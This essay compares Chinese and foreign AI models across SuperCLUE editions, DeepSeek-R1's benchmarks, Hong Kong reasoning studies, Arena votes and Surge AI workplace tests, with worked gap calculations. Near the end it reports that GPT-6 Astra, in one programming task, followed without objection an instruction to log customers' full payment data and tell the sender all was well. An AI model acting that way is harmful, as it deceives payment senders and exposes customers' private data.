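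Alter's main examples are American, but the same question applies to SuperCLUE. It accepts applications from the developers it ranks, and it responds to doubts about its position mainly by calling itself an independent third party, which doesn't tell readers who pays for the tests. Publishing a list of clients and fees with each edition would help a lot.

None of this is evidence that money changed a score. SuperCLUE scored three OpenAI models above every Chinese model, so it is unlikely to have been trying to flatter Chinese companies. But it ranks only the Chinese models, and their makers care a great deal about the order, so o1's high score doesn't show that the order was fair.

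SuperCLUE's ranking rules and its separate tests for different abilities also produce many winners. Three companies shared first place in January 2025, and three did again in November 2026. SenseTime (2026) advertised another "No.1 in China" for its score of 75.35 in SuperCLUE's December 2025 test of models that work with images. By February, ByteDance's Doubao led the Chinese models in the image test with 81.20, according to 天天值得买's *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), a reposted blog article about Chinese AI. These first places are real, but readers can learn little from them unless the company also gives the foreign scores and the date.

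### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, its first full reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, 12 days after the date on SuperCLUE's scores. The company trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without first being trained on worked examples, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start of training and split the process into several stages.

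DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the result with o1 and with DeepSeek-V3:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
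| MMLU (academic subjects) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

R1 beat o1 on three of the six tests, and their scores differed by more than a point only on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek went from 40 points behind o1 on AIME to slightly ahead in less than a month.

These are DeepSeek's own figures, for tests mostly in English, but Artificial Analysis also concluded that R1 had matched o1 within months. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gives the January version of R1 a score of 139 on the index that combines many benchmarks, close to the scores of a Google model from April 2025 (141) and an xAI model from June (140).

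R1's SuperCLUE score is less clear. According to 天天值得买, R1 once ranked first in China on a January list, but the article doesn't give the score. The list can't be the table dated 8 January, because R1 hadn't been released yet. It may be a later update, or the blogger may have confused R1 with V3.

Even without that score, R1 makes it much more plausible that the 15% gap came from OpenAI's head start of a few months in one method of training. If Chinese developers had been generally weaker, they should have taken longer to catch up, but DeepSeek came close to o1 about as soon as it had a full reasoning model of its own. The annual report happened to measure the gap near the end of OpenAI's head start.

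### SuperCLUE's later editions

According to the blog 天天值得买, SuperCLUE's annual report on 2025 found that Alibaba's Qwen tied with Google for the best mathematics score in the world and that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5-Thinking came first in writing code. The report also found that Chinese models were commonly weak at following exact instructions and avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts). The blog is a weak source, but SuperCLUE's November 2026 scores clearly show the weakness in following instructions.

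In March 2026 SuperCLUE tested 22 models. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro scored highest among the Chinese models, with 71.53. The blog 天天值得买 stresses that this was only 0.95 points behind GPT-5.4, which puts GPT-5.4 at 72.48. But GPT-5.4 ranked third, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best Chinese model trailed the best foreign model by at least 1.3%. The blog doesn't give the top model's score, so the exact gap can't be calculated from it.

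The July 2026 edition doesn't measure the gap between Chinese and foreign models, because SuperCLUE tested 12 Chinese models and no foreign ones. Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.8 points higher than Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek's best model came fourth, 快科技 reported. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still had the highest mathematics score, 78.95, and DeepSeek's models were cheap. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 were slow, with Kimi-K3 taking about three times as long as the fastest model.

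Foreign models were back in November. TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-4-Argon led the 19 models with 73.62, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol with 71.76. The best Chinese model was the open-weight Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 61.46. The gap was therefore

(73.62 − 61.46) / 73.62 ≈ 16.5%.

Two weeks later SuperCLUE added Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which scored 61.61, and Tencent's Hy4, which scored 61.01. That reduced the gap to 16.3%.

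The best foreign model led by about 12 points in both January 2025, when the gap was 15%, and November 2026. The two tests had very little in common, so the similar leads don't show that the gap stayed the same. A third of the January 2025 total came from arts, where the best Chinese model was slightly ahead. The November 2026 test consisted of agentic coding (programming in many steps with tools), mathematical reasoning, very long texts, exact instruction following and hallucination control. It no longer included role-play or creative writing.

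If arts is dropped from the January 2025 scores, o1 averaged 82.0 on Hard and science and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 63.4, a gap of 23%. The later gap of 16% suggests some narrowing, which makes the apparent standstill between the two editions less convincing. This is only a hint, because the remaining tasks also differ.

Most of the November gap came from instruction following:

| Task | Gemini-4-Argon | Best Chinese model | Gap |
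|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instruction following | 88.97 | Hy4, 50.00 | 44% |
| Hallucination control | 83.19 | Qwen4-Max, 73.61 | 12% |
| Very long texts | 95.63 | Hy4, 88.86 | 7% |

If the five tasks counted equally, instruction following accounted for at least 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between Gemini-4-Argon and Qwen4-Max. In January 2025, it was part of the Hard tasks, which also contributed more than half of o1's lead. Instruction following may be the most persistent weakness SuperCLUE has found in Chinese models, although one of them, R1, had matched o1 at mathematics.

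Some of the other weaknesses disappeared quickly. According to 快科技, Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points more than the Alibaba model it replaced, including 40.56 more on hallucination control and 33.42 more on long texts. Its average cost per question fell by 87%, to about 1.90 yuan. The overall gain, made within one edition, is much larger than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Some of it came from finishing tasks on which the old model had run out of time, so the old model's low score partly reflected its speed.

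The coding part of the test also appears to have been very small. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on it, 15.38 points more than their predecessors, which had timed out on 69.23% and 26.92% of the tasks. Those percentages are exactly 15, 4, 18 and 7 out of 26, so SuperCLUE probably used 26 coding tasks, or a multiple of that. With 26, each task is worth 3.8 points, and the standard error of a score near 58% is

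√(0.577 × 0.423 / 26) ≈ 0.097,

or almost ten points. If coding makes up a fifth of the total, it adds about two points of uncertainty to the total on its own. A one-point margin for ties is too narrow for a test like this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 58.95, and it may be as good as the three Chinese models that shared first place. Gemini's 12-point lead is less likely to be luck.

### What other evaluators found

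The University of Hong Kong ran two studies of reasoning in Chinese in 2025, and their results seem contradictory. In the first, which covered 36 models, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in its thinking mode came first with 93, just ahead of GPT-5. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, the later study by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models on academic olympiad problems and problems that combine text with images. American models led overall, although the Chinese version of the study places Doubao among the world's best on images.

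The difference in difficulty explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Six out of ten questions in the earlier study were easy, according to the university's press release, and the top models were close to full marks. On basic logic, OpenAI's o3 scored 97, Doubao 1.5 Pro 96 and DeepSeek-R1 92. On the harder olympiad problems in HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (2025), GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 48 and the best Chinese models scored 28, which is 42% lower. Doubao 1.5 Pro without its thinking mode scored 16. Both studies were in Chinese, so language can't explain why the Chinese models did so much worse on the harder one.

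The Hong Kong results also raise a doubt about SuperCLUE's January 2025 ranking. 360zhinao2-o1 shared first place among Chinese models in that ranking, but in the Hong Kong tests it tied for last on the olympiad problems with 7 points, below GPT-4o's 12 and GLM-4-Plus's 13. It was also among the weakest models at basic logic, and correctly answered fewer than 60% of the questions with several premises. The university may have tested a different version, and its questions covered far fewer abilities than SuperCLUE's. Still, a model that was among China's best at the start of the year should not have struggled so much with basic logic a few months later.

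OpenCompass (司南), another Chinese evaluation group, also put a Google model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, first in its January 2026 ranking of 26 models. The group's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* placed models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and Alibaba in the top ten and found that the leading Chinese models used tools as accurately as any in the world.

User votes show the smallest difference. Arena, as LMArena is now called, lets people ask whatever they like, in any language, and choose between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max was fifth in early August with 1,496 points, 13 behind Claude Fable 5. On the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 13 points means that users prefer the leader

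1 / (1 + 10^(−13/400)) ≈ 52%

of the time. Most people would not notice that in ordinary use. But ordinary questions are exactly where strong models are hard to tell apart, so votes are poor evidence about the most difficult tasks.

The opposite extreme comes from three workplace tests that Surge AI published in autumn 2026. They cover senior-level programming (sudo L7), complicated spreadsheets (GDP.xlsx) and long tasks in medicine and finance (DAYJOB). Alter sets their results beside the Artificial Analysis index, and the gap formula gives very different answers:

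| Test | Language | Leading model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Mostly English | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 5% |
| SuperCLUE, November 2026 | Chinese | Gemini-4-Argon, 73.62 | Qwen4-Max, 61.61 | 16% |
| GDP.xlsx | Apparently English | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3 | GLM 5.3, 21.4 | 44% |
| sudo L7 | Apparently English | Claude Opus 5.5, 41.7 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 20.6 | 51% |
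| DAYJOB, medicine | Apparently English | Claude Opus 5.5, 24.7 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2.0 | 92% |

Surge's tests reward judgement as well as correct work. One sudo L7 task includes an instruction to write full payment messages to a log whenever processing fails, and then to tell the sender that all is well. An experienced engineer would object, because payments could get lost and the log would contain customers' private data. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction without objecting. The Chinese models' low scores may therefore partly reflect a failure to question instructions, which is almost the opposite of what SuperCLUE's instruction-following task measures.

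Alter gives several reasons not to take these large gaps at face value. Surge ran Claude and GPT inside their developers' own coding tools but put GLM, Kimi and Hunyuan in a third-party one. It tested Kimi K3, although K3.1 Pro was already out. The medical tasks involve American insurance and regulations. There are only 65 of them, so the differences between Chinese models on them are close to meaningless.

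Some of these objections are stronger than others. Qwen ran in Alibaba's own coding tool and still solved only half as many sudo L7 tasks as Claude, so the choice of tool can't explain that result. American regulations could explain much of the medical result, but not the programming one. Testing newer versions would probably help the Chinese models most. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 45, against 36 for the V4 Pro that Surge tested. There is probably a large gap on long professional tasks, though 92% overstates it.

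In one week of October 2026, Chinese models were used far more than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. They processed 79 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, while American models processed 17 trillion. Alter attributes this to low prices and to tasks that a model can finish in one step. For such tasks, a slightly weaker but much cheaper model is often the better choice.
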